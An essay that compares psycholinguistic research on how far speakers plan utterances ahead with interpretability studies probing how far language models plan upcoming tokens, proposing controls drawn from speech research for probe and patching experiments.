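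Some grammars seem to force speakers to work out structure first, as they would under hierarchical incrementality. In Norwegian, a red house is "et rødt hus" but a red car is "en rød bil", so the article and adjective depend on the noun that follows. A speaker who hasn't yet settled anything about that noun can't be sure of choosing the right article.

English questions let researchers separate structure from word order. In "Which maids did the nurses tickle?", the maids come first but the nurses are the subject. Do and Kaiser found that people preparing such questions looked first at the nurses, about 400 milliseconds after the scene appeared, and soon afterward at the maids. This pattern is hard to explain if order of mention alone decides what speakers prepare. In *Ways of looking ahead*, Lee, Brown-Schmidt and Watson (2013) similarly distinguish the size of planned chunks from the structure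 of planning, and point out that earlier researchers had mostly studied size and paid relatively little attention to structure.

The two views disagree most directly about verbs. A verb determines who can be the subject and who the object, so perhaps a speaker has to choose it before saying the first noun. *Word Order and Voice Influence the Timing of Verb Planning in German* describes a model by Ferreira that assumes this. Lindsley's experiments in the 1970s give the model some support, since English speakers took longer to start saying "the man greets" than "the man". But when Schriefers, Teruel and Meinshausen (1998) tested German speakers with distracting verbs, the distractors delayed the start only if the sentence began with the verb. Otherwise, people apparently started speaking before they had chosen the verb.

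Momma and colleagues propose that speakers need the verb before they prepare its object, but not before they prepare an ordinary subject. This explains why, in Japanese, where the verb comes last, a distracting verb delayed sentences that began with the object but not those that began with the subject. The proposal also predicts that English speakers need the verb early for some subjects. Many linguists treat the subject of "The doctor is floating" as a kind of object, because floating happens to the doctor, but treat the subject of "The doctor is sleeping" as an ordinary subject. As predicted, related verbs delayed the start of the first sentence but not the second.

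In 2021, Momma and Ferreira had people say sentences such as "The octopus below the spoon is boiling". People were slower to begin speaking when they heard or saw a word related to "boil", such as "melt", but not when the word was related to "spoon", such as "knife". They had apparently prepared the verb before speaking, even though it comes five words after "octopus", and left the nearer word "spoon" for later. With verbs like "sleep", the results varied across experiments and people.

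If this is right, researchers have to measure each piece of content separately, because speakers don't plan everything up to some point ahead. A planning horizon of five words for "boiling" does not show how far ahead the speaker planned "spoon".

Hierarchical incrementality is the better supported view of how speakers plan structure, but that doesn't mean they retrieve most of their words early. A speaker can know that a noun is coming, and what role it will play, before retrieving it. Much of the evidence for linear incrementality concerns word retrieval, so both views can be partly right about the same sentence. How far speakers look ahead also varies with time pressure, memory load and the difficulty of the sentence.

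### How scope differs from message to sound

Speakers seem to plan their message, the idea they want to express, further ahead than any other part of an utterance. Griffin and Bock (2000) showed people pictures of events and asked some to describe the event and others to find the character being acted on. For about the first 300 milliseconds, neither group looked more at one character than the other. The speakers then looked at the character they would make the subject of their sentence. Griffin and Bock concluded that people first grasp who is doing what to whom and only then begin to put it into words.

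Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015) point out that if people can grasp a simple scene in a few hundred milliseconds, they may have the complete message before they speak and still find its words piece by piece. Finding words this way is therefore weak evidence that speakers also plan the message in pieces. Experiments that change the message while the speaker is preparing it provide more direct evidence, because the speaker has to plan the new information separately.

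In longer descriptions, planning may extend over several sentences. *Planning to be incremental* finds that people describing a scene organise what they say into meaningful clusters. Grouping items this way leaves a speaker with less to remember than holding them all in a flat list.

Speakers can also plan structure beyond the first phrase. Smith and Wheeldon compared one-clause sentences, such as "The cup moves up", with two-clause sentences, such as "The cup moves up and the hat and the chair move down". People took 142 milliseconds longer to start the two-clause sentences, so they must have done some work on the second clause in advance. But a longer opening phrase still delayed them, by 78 milliseconds in two-clause sentences and 195 in one-clause sentences, so the first phrase apparently has priority.

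In 2021, Momma found a way to detect whether speakers plan structure across a clause boundary. English speakers can say "Who does the artist think that the chef is chasing?" but not "Who does the artist think that is chasing the ballerina?" Momma first had people read sentences containing an optional "that", which made them more inclined to use it. They were then slower to start speaking, but only for questions in which "that" would be ungrammatical. Since the problem arises after the fifth word but delayed the first, speakers must have settled that part of the structure before they began to speak.

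Martin and colleagues studied two patients with brain damage who had trouble keeping words in short-term memory. One mainly lost the words' meanings, and the other mainly lost their sounds. Long opening phrases caused marked difficulty for the first patient but not for the second. The extra preparation for "the dog and the foot" therefore seems to involve meaning rather than sound.

For sounds, the unit of planning is probably the phonological word, meaning a word and any unstressed syllables that follow it. In "the cup and the hat", the first phonological word is "the cup and the". Zhang and Zhang describe an experiment by Wheeldon and Lahiri in which the complexity of this first unit determined how long people took to start speaking.

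When a speaker starts to talk, they can therefore have worked out part of a later clause, chosen one or two nouns, and prepared only the first few syllables. All three correctly describe how far ahead the speaker has planned, and the differences between these levels are much larger than most disagreements within any one level.

### Reading upcoming words from the brain

Recordings of brain activity come closest to a probe on a hidden state, with a classifier reading the recorded signals instead.

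In *From Thought to Action* (2025), researchers recorded the brain activity of 35 skilled typists as they typed sentences, using magnetic or electrical sensors outside the head. Before each word, they detected representations of the context, then of the word, then of its syllables and finally of its letters, which is roughly the order that traditional models of speaking predict. Representations of context changed slowly over the sentence, while those of letters changed quickly. The researchers suggest that these changes let the brain represent several successive letters at once without mixing them up.

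The result supports the order of the levels more strongly than it supports a long planning horizon. A representation of the context presumably reflects the words already typed as well as the next one, so it could be detectable before the typist has chosen the next word. Text-only baselines address the same problem in language models.

The task also affects whether a signal can be attributed to planning. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Dynamics in Prespeech Semantic Category Decoding*, recorded from electrodes on the brains of 20 people as they read words from a screen. From activity in the half-second after a word appeared, a classifier could detect whether the word was related to the body. But because participants were shown the word, the signal could come from understanding it as easily as from preparing to say it.

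In *Decoding words during sentence production*, Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on one task and tested them on another. Patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain first named pictures, one word at a time, and the classifiers learned the pattern of activity for each of six words. The classifiers could also detect these patterns when the patients described scenes in full sentences, so the researchers could track which word a patient was processing. Because the classifiers had never been trained on sentences, they could not have succeeded by learning which words tend to follow one another. However, they had only six words to choose from, which made the task far easier than picking out the next word of an ordinary conversation.

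## Confounds in speech studies and their counterparts in language models

In 1998, Brysbaert and colleagues asked French and Dutch speakers to add a one-digit number to a two-digit number and say the answer aloud. French speakers say 25 as "twenty-five", while Dutch speakers say "five and twenty". French speakers started 56 milliseconds sooner when they saw 21 + 4 than when they saw 4 + 21, and Dutch speakers started 51 milliseconds sooner with the opposite order. People seemed to begin talking once they knew the first part of the answer, and to work out the rest as they went.

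Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, gave 96 students a harder version of the task and found little sign of this. The students added pairs of two-digit numbers, such as 21 + 26. A third of them said only the sum, a third said "Forty-seven is the answer", and a third said "The answer is forty-seven". On sums without carrying, all three groups took about 2.3 seconds to start speaking. They took longer when either the tens or the ones were hard to add, even if they had "The answer is" to say first. They did the sum before speaking, although they could have done it while saying those three words.

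Careful studies of speech often disagree like this. A delay or a glance can have several causes, and people plan further ahead in some situations than in others. Researchers who study planning in language models face similar problems.

### What a deadline changes

Ferreira and Swets tested 50 more students under time pressure. A bar on the screen shrank over two to four seconds, and the computer beeped if time ran out. Everyone now had to say "The answer is" before giving the sum. These students started speaking after 634 milliseconds, compared with 2,281 for the earlier group on the same problems, and made no more mistakes than that group had.

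The students did some of the work while talking. The average utterance grew from 1,232 to 1,771 milliseconds, and students spent longer on the words "The answer is" when either digit was hard to work out. But hard digits still delayed the start by 26 milliseconds, so the students had begun to work on the end of the sentence before they said the first word.

Ferreira and Swets conclude that how far people plan ahead is partly a matter of strategy. I think that's right, but their experiments differed in more than the deadline. In the first, the sum disappeared from the screen as soon as the student spoke, which made starting early risky. In the second, the sum stayed on the screen, and easier sums were mixed in.

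The comparison also shows that a late start can make speaking seem to require more preparation than it does. Students in the first experiment prepared nearly everything in advance, but the second experiment suggests they could have spoken with much less preparation.

### Harder messages and longer plans

A student who hasn't added the ones doesn't yet know what to say. The delay in the first experiment may therefore come entirely from working out the message, and we can't infer from it whether the student had also chosen the words. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka similarly argue that studies of planning scope typically don't establish whether speakers are preparing the message or the sentence.

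Equal start times can mislead too. *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Individual Differences in Speech Planning* (Swets, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which people described abstract shapes. Those with a listener in the room gave more detailed descriptions than those without one, but took no longer to start.

In another of their examples, a 2014 study, speakers told a partner how to move pictures around a screen. Some screens showed two cats, one with four legs and one with three, so the speaker had to make clear which cat should go where. Speakers had to notice the second cat early to realise that "the cat" would be ambiguous. People with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, spent more of their preparation time looking at the second cat. They were also more likely to say "four-legged", yet they took no longer to start speaking, so they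 had apparently planned further ahead in the same time.

Difficulty can distort measurements of a model's horizon in a similar way. Suppose a probe can read the answer to 2 + 2 thirty tokens before the model writes it, but the answer to 17 × 23 only three tokens before. The gap may arise because the easier answer was available sooner, not because the model has a greater tendency to plan ahead on the first problem.

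### Active words that the speaker hasn't chosen

*Planning ahead* (Konopka, 2012) describes an experiment in which people named two objects shown side by side. While their eyes were moving from the first object to the second, the researchers replaced the second picture with another. People needed less time on the new picture if its name sounded the same as the old one's, as with a baseball bat and the animal called a bat. They must have started to activate the old picture's name before looking straight at that picture, although they never had to name it.

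Picture-word interference, in which an irrelevant word slows the speaker, has the same weakness. If "monkey" delays a sentence that ends in "camel", the speaker was probably already processing "camel" but may not have chosen it. Wheeldon and Konopka report simulations by Oppenheim and Nozari in which quite different rules for selecting a word produce the same interference. Meyer's results are therefore better evidence that the second noun was active before speech began than that the speaker had chosen it.

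The same question applies to the candidate rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A researcher who probes only for the word the model went on to write will not find out how many other words were equally easy to decode.

### Experiments that teach people a strategy

In Smith and Wheeldon's experiments with moving pictures, the sentence with the short opening phrase began "The dog moves" and always used the same verb. If speakers prefer to have two content words ready before they start, the repeated verb alone would have made this sentence easier to start. Martin and colleagues varied the verbs and still found that speakers started later when the opening phrase was longer, which makes this explanation unlikely.

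Other strategies do affect the results. Wheeldon and colleagues (2013) showed people one of the pictures in advance. When people couldn't predict where that object would come in the sentence, the preview helped them start speaking sooner only if the object belonged to the first phrase. When the previewed object was always the second one they named, the preview helped even if the object came after the first phrase. People had learned how the experiment worked and planned further ahead to take advantage of it.

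A probe can also learn patterns in an experiment's design. If every training prompt puts the target word eight tokens after the line break, the probe may do well on new prompts of the same form and fail on others. The model itself may pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

Repeated sentence frames are harder to correct for because they can make speakers plan either less or further ahead. Someone who says "The A and the B are above the C" many times may plan one word at a time, as people can do efficiently when reading out a list. But Konopka's experiments suggest that using a structure just once can make people plan further ahead the next time they use it.

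### Practice, load and language

Konopka had 128 students describe pictures with sentences such as "The axe and the saw are above the cup". If speakers start later when the first two nouns are related, like "axe" and "saw", than when they are unrelated, this suggests that they are already working on the second noun before they speak. Just before each sentence, the students described another picture using either the same sentence structure or a different one.

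In a second experiment with 96 students, the less common noun always came first. For half of the sentences, the students had recently said that noun in a separate task. The table gives the delay caused by related nouns.

| First noun | After the same structure | After a different structure |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: more common | 51 ms | 8 ms |
| Experiment 1: less common | 7 ms | 31 ms |
| Experiment 2: less common, said recently | 70 ms | 7 ms |
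| Experiment 2: less common, not said recently | 29 ms | 60 ms |

Repeating the structure seems to have extended planning from one noun to two when the first noun was easy to find, but it had no such effect when that noun was hard to find. Konopka argues that students may have had the longer phrase ready but been held up by its first word, so the measure didn't detect the extra planning. The 60-millisecond delay in the last row doesn't fit this pattern. Konopka suggests that people look ahead for help when both the word and the structure are difficult. That explanation would need a separate test.

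The evidence is weaker than the figures of 51 and 70 make it look. In the first experiment, the test of the whole pattern was statistically significant across pictures but not across people, and the reverse was true in the second. Combining the two experiments gave clearer support for the effect with easy first nouns.

Cognitive load can reduce how far ahead speakers plan, but not every kind of load does. Wagner, Jescheniak and Schriefers (2010), in *On the flexibility of grammatical advance planning during sentence production*, found that speakers retrieve fewer words in advance when the sentence structure varies from trial to trial, according to Wheeldon and Konopka. In *Planning sentences while doing other things at the same time*, Klaus, Mädebach and colleagues had people speak while remembering either verbal or visual and spatial material. Swets and colleagues report that only the verbal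 task reduced how far ahead people prepared the sounds of words.

Load does not reliably narrow planning, because difficulty can also make people plan more. When Dutch speakers described events in English, their second language, they took in more of the event before turning to the first noun than they did in Dutch. Wheeldon and Konopka suggest that starting early is riskier in a second language because the speaker may get stuck.

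How far ahead people plan may depend on the language they speak. Swets and colleagues found that English and German speakers planned further ahead than French speakers doing the same task. French nearly always puts a description after the noun, so a speaker can say "le chat" before deciding how to distinguish it from another cat. People's general processing speed predicted how far ahead they planned in French, but not in English or German. The link between working memory and planning reported for English in 2014 didn't reappear, and Wheeldon and Konopka describe the patterns in the newer data as not robust. I would trust the difference between languages more than any claim about which mental ability explains it.

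Similar trade-offs appear in typing. In *Speakers and typers adapt their planning strategies to meet sentence production demands*, Yeaton, Upadhye and colleagues (2025) had 38 people speak and 23 type sentences they had just heard. In both groups, later starts were followed by faster production. A researcher who measures only the start time or only the speed would therefore miss the trade-off.

### Averages and missing effects

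An average delay of 51 milliseconds could mean that everyone was a little slower, or that some were much slower and the rest were unaffected. When Konopka divided the students into faster and slower starters, only the slower ones showed the delay after a repeated structure. So the conclusion that speakers plan two nouns ahead may be true of only about half of them.

But the study used start times both to decide which students were slow and to measure the effect. Any delay shows up more clearly in people who start later, so the faster students may have been doing something similar that was too brief to detect.

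Null results need the same caution. In the first experiment, common nouns after a different structure gave a delay of only 8 milliseconds, which Konopka interprets as speakers planning one noun at a time. But the margin of error was ±39 milliseconds, so a delay as small as Meyer's could easily have been present. Wheeldon and Konopka add that null results are hard to publish, so the literature probably contains too few of them.

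Both problems also occur with language models. If swapping a hidden state changes the ending in 30% of runs, the swap may work in about 30% of runs on every prompt, or it may always work on 30% of the prompts and never on the rest. If the swap never changes the ending, the model may hold the same information at another position, as Gemma 3 27B seems to do with rhymes.

### Should the speech dispute guide work on models?

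Speech research can inform work on language models because researchers in both fields have to infer plans they can't observe directly. They can mistake a word that is only active for one that has been chosen, and they can draw general conclusions about how far ahead people or models plan from a single task.

A horizon measured on couplets may be a poor guide to how early the same model settles on an answer to a question. In Gemma 2 9B, *What's the plan?* traced the effect of steering on four couplets to two attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions). Copying over only those two heads' steered activity reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect. The heads that carry rhyme information contributed little when the model answered questions.

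A language model uses the same amount of computation for every token, so it can do more computation only by writing more tokens. The time a speaker takes to start talking, which speech researchers rely on, therefore has no direct counterpart in language models.

Speakers who prepare more usually have to start later, whereas a model that prepares for later words might predict the current word less well. To estimate how much worse, Wu and colleagues trained a second GPT-2 to predict only the next token while reading the ordinary model's hidden states at earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, against 3.28 for the ordinary model, so preparing for later tokens worsened the ordinary model's next-token predictions very little, at least at this size. The conflict between starting quickly and speaking fluently, which explains much of the variation in people, may therefore have little influence on models.

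A speaker also has to remember prepared words until saying them, while a model can look back at its context at any step. The model can often retrieve what it needs just before using it, so it has less need to prepare early. Findings about human working memory are unlikely to carry over to models.

Researchers also have far more control over a model than over a speaker. A person can say a sentence for the first time only once, and practice may change how far ahead they plan. *What's the plan?* sampled 50 continuations of each test line, with no practice effect between them. Researchers can also change a model's hidden state without changing the text. If they could do the same with people, it would settle many of the arguments about how speakers plan.

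Language models learn from text that people planned, which is the most awkward difference from speech studies. Someone writing a couplet often knows the rhyme in advance and picks words that lead up to it. A model could learn which words tend to precede which endings and reproduce the pattern without using any representation of the ending. Its hidden states might still predict the ending quite well.

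One way to check whether a probe detects commitment is to have the model and a person continue the same opening. The model's hidden states are identical until the two texts diverge. If the probe predicts the person's ending from those states as well as it predicts the model's, it is probably detecting what usually comes next in such texts. If it predicts the model's ending better, that suggests commitment but doesn't establish it, because a model's own text may be more predictable.

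I think speech research is useful for choosing controls but not for predicting how models will behave. The fact that a speaker prepares one phrase gives us no reason to expect a model to do so. But model researchers can make most of the same mistakes that have misled psychologists.

| Confound | Form in speech | Form in models | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder message taken for a longer plan | Hard sums delay the start | An easy answer is readable earlier than a hard one | Vary difficulty and distance separately |
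| Active word taken for a chosen one | A related word interferes with the second noun | A probe finds several possible rhymes | Probe for unwritten alternatives too, and sample continuations |
| Strategy learned from the task | People exploit a preview that always shows the second object | A fixed template reveals where the target will come | Vary the template and the distance, and test on new templates |
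| Mixture hidden by an average | Only slower starters show a delay | A swap always works on some prompts and never on others | Report each prompt separately, with many samples |
| Weak measure taken for no plan | A difficult first word hides work on the second | Another position holds the same information | Change several positions together, and check that the method detects a known effect |
| One task's scope taken for a fixed trait | A deadline or a different language changes the plan | Rhymes and answers depend on different parts of the model | Test several tasks, and name the task with every horizon |
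| Predictable text taken for a plan | A brain signal may reflect a word just read | Hidden states reflect patterns in human writing | Compare with a text-only predictor, and change the hidden state while keeping the text fixed |

### Borrowed citations and borrowed designs

Papers on model planning cite this research, but the two I expected would borrow from it use it only as motivation. Wu and colleagues open by saying that people are known to think ahead while speaking. Much of the research they cite for this is about how people predict language they are about to hear or read, which is a different skill from planning what to say. Their main method, myopic training, has no equivalent in speech studies because researchers can't retrain a person from scratch.

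*What's the plan?* cites Ferreira and Swets and several other speech studies in one sentence about the strategies people use to plan ahead. Its own method relies on steering and on regenerating the last word of a line. One of its tests, which checks whether the model writes "a" or "an" to match an upcoming noun, resembles the argument from Norwegian articles, but the paper presents this test as an extension of its steering method and doesn't trace it to speech research.

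None of this weakens either paper's results, but citing Ferreira and Swets doesn't mean that these experiments have dealt with the problems Ferreira and Swets raised. Their most useful finding for this purpose is that people plan the same sentence differently when the demands change, and neither paper follows it up.

Researchers could easily adapt the sums for language models by asking for 21 + 26 and having the model reply with the bare number, with "The answer is" and the number, or with a longer introduction. Probing the hidden states at each introductory word could show when the tens and ones digits become readable, and swapping those states could show when the digits start to affect the answer. Removing the introduction would be the closest equivalent to a deadline, because the model would lose the computation it could have done on those words. Wu and colleagues found some evidence in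 multiplication tasks that preparing ahead lets models use such filler tokens.

Researchers would need to check how the model's tokenizer splits numbers. If "47" is a single token, the model can't output the tens while still computing the ones, as a speaker can, so the comparison isn't valid.

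## Reading upcoming content from hidden states

A researcher can train a separate probe for each distance k to measure how far ahead a model's tokens can be predicted from its hidden states. The researcher has the model continue many texts and stores the hidden state at every position i. The probe for distance k uses the hidden state at position i to predict the token at position i + k, so the probe for k = 1 predicts the token the model is about to write. The researcher trains the probes on some of the texts, tests them on the rest, and plots accuracy against k.

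Accuracy falls as k grows, but not to zero, because a probe can always guess a comma or "the" and sometimes be right. The curve therefore needs a baseline, which is the accuracy of a predictor with no access to the hidden state. If A(k) is the probe's accuracy and B(k) is the accuracy of the best baseline, the decodable horizon is

K = the largest k at which A(k) − B(k) is reliably above zero

The same procedure works for a property of the text, such as which animal a story will introduce. In that case k is the number of tokens until the animal appears.

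K depends partly on the amount of test data. With enough of it, even an advantage of half a percentage point is reliable, so the horizon can grow only because the researcher collected more text. A graph of the advantage at each distance is more informative than K alone.

Careless testing can also make the measured horizon too long. A model with 30 layers gives 30 curves, and the best may beat the baseline by luck, so the researcher should choose the layer on separate data. All positions from one text should go into the same split, either training or test, because the token three places after one position is also the token two places after the next. Otherwise, a probe could be trained on its test answers.

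### The first few tokens after the next one

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied how much information a single hidden state contains about the next four tokens. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, and text from the Pile, the large collection that served as GPT-J's training data. They used 100,000 positions for training and 1,000 for testing, all where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly.

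The simplest probes were linear. At a middle layer, they predicted the token after next (k = 2) about a quarter of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which uses only how often one token follows another. One of the linear probes took a hidden state of 4,096 numbers as input and had an output for each of the 50,400 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, so it had about 206 million weights to learn from 100,000 examples. A low score from such a probe may reflect the shortage of examples more than what the hidden state contains.

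Pal and colleagues therefore tried using GPT-J itself to decode the hidden states. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". They copied the hidden state at "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and checked whether GPT-J again continued with "New York City". They then replaced the handwritten prompt with ten vectors trained to extract as much information as possible about the later tokens. With this learned prompt, accuracy at k = 2 rose above 48%.

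This figure probably overstates what the hidden state contains. According to the equations in the paper, the new run receives the correct tokens in between, so "New" is already in its text when it predicts "York". GPT-J could often finish the phrase from that alone, and it predicts English text far better than a bigram model does. Putting an unrelated hidden state in the same place would show how much of the 48% comes from GPT-J's ability to predict the tokens without the original hidden state. The choice of positions also favours predictable text.

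The next token was easiest to read from the last layer, but later tokens were easiest to read from the middle layers. This difference is harder to explain as guesswork from the text in between, which should help equally whichever layer the state came from. The middle layers therefore seem to carry extra information about what follows.

The experiment doesn't give a horizon, because it stopped at four tokens and included the bigram baseline only for k = 2.

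### Why later tokens are readable at all

If the hidden state at "in" represents New York City as a whole because that is the best way to predict "New", a probe could read "York" and "City" from it even though the model computed nothing specifically to predict them. Wu and colleagues would call this breadcrumbs. With pre-caching, the state would contain information that only the later tokens need, but the probe's score could be the same.

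Their comparison of ordinary and myopic training can distinguish between the two explanations, which a probe can't. A myopic model still reads the hidden states at earlier positions, but training treats them as fixed numbers, so the loss at later positions never changes how the model computes them. The small difference in loss between the two kinds of GPT-2 doesn't by itself rule out a lot of preparation, because a model might predict each next token much worse than it could and make up the whole loss later using what it had prepared. This is unlikely, because the second GPT-2, which read the ordinary model's hidden states, predicted the next token only slightly better. The myopic GPT-2 was slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but fell behind as the text grew longer and there was more earlier computation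 to draw on. We would expect this pattern if the ordinary model did a small amount of pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues cut their training texts to 64 tokens, so the models could not learn to prepare for anything further away. For the tests on larger models, they took models that had already had ordinary training and continued with myopic training. These results show that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, but not what a large model would learn if its training were myopic from the start.

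Their artificial task, in which a model sometimes had to add up the sines of ten earlier numbers, is a good example of sound probing. The numbers were random, and a number x has almost no linear relation to sin(10x), so a linear probe can't compute the sine itself. If it finds the sine in a hidden state, the model must have computed it. After the first layer, the probes found only the sine of the number at the same position. After the second, they also found the sines of the ten previous numbers, so the model had computed each sine at its own number's position and then copied it to later positions.

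It did so even when only 1% of positions required the sum. In that case, the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so most of the work was wasted. The ordinary model still reached an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic one. Transformers can evidently learn to prepare for something that probably won't happen, provided that preparing takes few resources and they can't do the work later.

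### How quickly the signal fades

Ma and Rui measured the horizon in ordinary text as a check on their work with rhymes. If distant tokens can be predicted from a hidden state in any kind of text, success with couplets would mean little. They took 1,200 passages from the Pile, had three models continue them, and trained linear probes to predict tokens at several distances. A prediction counted as correct if the true token was among the probe's five best guesses. The baseline was a unigram model, which uses only how common each token is.

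Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At k = 8, the probes were no better than the baseline at any layer in any of the three models. With about 21,000 test tokens, the margin of error was about half a percentage point, so any advantage the probes had must have been very small.

By this measure, the decodable horizon in ordinary text is under eight tokens. Because a unigram model ignores the preceding text, a baseline that used the last few words would do better at short distances and might shorten the horizon further. However, as with GPT-J, the probes were trained to predict over a whole vocabulary from only 1,000 passages, so more data or a more flexible probe might extend the horizon.

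Xu and colleagues trained probes on the written reasoning of two models and tested them up to eight tokens ahead. In a model they had trained on the same tasks, the probes' top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for only the next two tokens. The first of these is the token the model is about to write, so only the second counts as foresight. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model.

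The two results are hard to compare because Xu and colleagues use a fixed threshold, "more than half the time", rather than a baseline. A probe that was right 30% of the time at k = 6 would fail their test but could easily pass Ma and Rui's.

The signal reached further ahead on a few tasks, such as counting digits in a list. But on these tasks the model reasons in a fixed pattern, going through the list one item at a time. A probe that has learned the pattern can predict many upcoming tokens even if the model hasn't prepared any of them. The tasks with the longest horizons may therefore give the weakest evidence of planning.

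### Mutual information instead of a probe

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues distrust accuracy as a measure because it mixes what the hidden state contains with what the probe has learned. Their alternative uses the short codes into which they compressed the hidden states of small GPT-style models. One code, a, summarised everything the model had computed while reading the prompt. Another, b, summarised the final hidden state from which the model chose a particular later token. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information:

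I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ], over all pairs of codes

If the codes are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), so every logarithm is zero and so is the sum. The more one code reduces uncertainty about the other, the larger the sum.

On strings from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. The other task was to find a path between two points on a small map, given its connections in random order. The start was always 1 and the goal was always 2, so a correct answer might be "1 11 8 2". On this task, the information didn't fade in the same way. On short paths, the prompt's code contained more information about the second stop than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

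A model that didn't plan ahead could also produce a persistent signal. The map is in the prompt, and every step of a correct path depends on it. Even if the model looked up each connection only when it needed one, its later hidden states would still be related to the prompt. The result shows that, as expected, later steps depend on the prompt for longer in path finding than in the grammar, but it doesn't show when the model chose those steps.

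Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. They also divide each set of values by its own maximum, so a value of one fifth may not represent the same amount of information on two different tasks. The shapes of the curves can be compared, but there is no natural cutoff for where the horizon ends. The method avoids a probe but relies on a trained compressor, so the result still depends on what the compressor keeps.

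### The dispute over story animals

Much larger claims about planning come from experiments on whole responses. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained small neural networks to predict six properties of the coming response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
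- the animal that a story would introduce
- the answer to a multiple-choice question that the model had to explain first
- whether its answer to a hard question would be right
- whether it would correctly agree or disagree with a statement

Dong and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a basic version and a version trained to follow instructions. The probes beat random guessing on all six properties. They also worked, less accurately, on a dataset other than the one used in training, so the probes had learned more than the quirks of one set of prompts. Within each model family, the probes did better on larger models. Dong and colleagues concluded that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt.

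Hanna and Ameisen's story-animal test was a replication of this work. They used the opening sentences of 1,000 children's stories, each followed by the same instruction to introduce a new animal, and kept the stories with the four most common animals, usually at least 600 stories. In Llama-3 8B, one of the original models, the probe scored 0.6 to 0.7. This supports the original finding, since guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. In the Qwen3 family, the probe scored nearly 0.6 in two models and less than 0.5 in the others.

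The swap casts doubt on planning. It replaced the hidden states at the last prompt token with those from a second story with a different animal. This guarantees that the response opens with the second story's first token, and any later token that attends to that position also gets the second story's values. If the last prompt token encoded the choice of animal, the second story's animal should usually appear, but it appeared in fewer than 10% of runs. The animal changed in fewer than 30% of runs, sometimes to a third animal, so the swap could disturb the choice without transferring it.

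However, the plan may be spread over several positions. Hanna and Ameisen accept that if several features carry the plan, a researcher would have to change all of them to get a strong effect. They patched every layer at the last token, which ruled out a plan spread over that token's layers, but every earlier token kept its original hidden states. The model could have selected a fox while processing the instruction, stored this at several tokens, and retrieved it from the ones they didn't patch.

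A researcher could test this reply by replacing the hidden states over the entire instruction with those from the other story's prompt, leaving the states of the opening sentence in place. The instruction follows the opening sentence and has the same wording in every prompt, so the text would not change, but any plan formed after the opening sentence would come from the other story. If the original animal still appeared, the model would probably be choosing it from the opening sentence while writing. If the second animal appeared, the instruction's hidden states would be affecting the output, although they might carry the story's subject rather than a choice of animal.

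The probe may also be picking up the subject of the story. A story that begins beside a pond is likely to lead to a duck or a frog, and the hidden state at the end of the prompt presumably contains information about the pond. A probe can learn which animals go with ponds, and the model can make the same connection several words later. This would explain both the good score and the failed swap without the model holding a plan at any position. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing, which doesn't rule out this explanation. A classifier that read only the opening sentence would be a better comparison.

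On balance, Hanna and Ameisen make the stronger argument about control. The last prompt token doesn't determine the animal in the models they tested, though the swap worked better in Llama-3 8B than in the others. They haven't shown that the animal was still undecided at that point. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the hidden states influence the response, but some of the uses they propose don't require such influence. For example, a company could use a forecast of a response's length to allocate computing power even if the forecast was based entirely on the question's subject.

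### Other signs of a plan for the whole response

The other five properties also need text baselines, because a question's wording gives some indication of how long the answer will be and how likely the model is to get it wrong. For example, Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict the length of a model's reasoning. The probes did well on counting digits, but only because a longer list takes longer to count and the list's length is available from the prompt. They did poorly on another puzzle, where the length of the reasoning didn't depend on the length of the prompt.

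Dong and colleagues also tracked the animal probe's accuracy through the response. It was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again shortly before the animal appeared. They interpret this as the model starting with a rough outline, then writing word by word, then forming a clearer plan. But they trained the probe only on the last token of the prompt, so its accuracy could fall in the middle just because the model stores the same information in a different form there. Training a new probe at each point would show whether the plan fades or is only stored differently.

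Asking a model about its upcoming response is no substitute for probing its hidden states. When Dong and colleagues had models estimate the length of their own responses, the basic versions' estimates had almost no relation to the actual lengths, and most of the others did only slightly better. The probes did much better, but they had been trained on many examples of each model's response lengths, while the models had received at most a few examples in the prompt. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how well a model could learn to report its own plans.

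### What a baseline can rule out

A text-only predictor is the most important control, but it raises a difficulty of principle. A model computes its hidden state h from the text x and nothing else, so h can't contain any information about the later content y that x lacks:

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y)

A probe could never outperform a perfect text-only predictor, because the predictor could run a copy of the model. When a probe outperforms a weaker text-only predictor, the result shows that the model has made the information easier to extract, relative to that predictor. Anyone who publishes a horizon should report how strong the predictor was, because a stronger one can only shorten the horizon.

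For a different check, the researcher shuffles the labels so that each training text has the label of another text, trains a new probe on them and tests it on fresh texts. Because the shuffled labels don't match the texts, the probe should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the test texts probably overlap with the training texts, or some labels are much more common than others.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) applied both controls to content the model never writes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues had found that, on short paths, a model's prompt code held 7.6 times as much information about a correct path it didn't take as about a wrong one. Sion asked what evidence would show that a probe was reading such a path from the hidden state rather than working it out from other clues.

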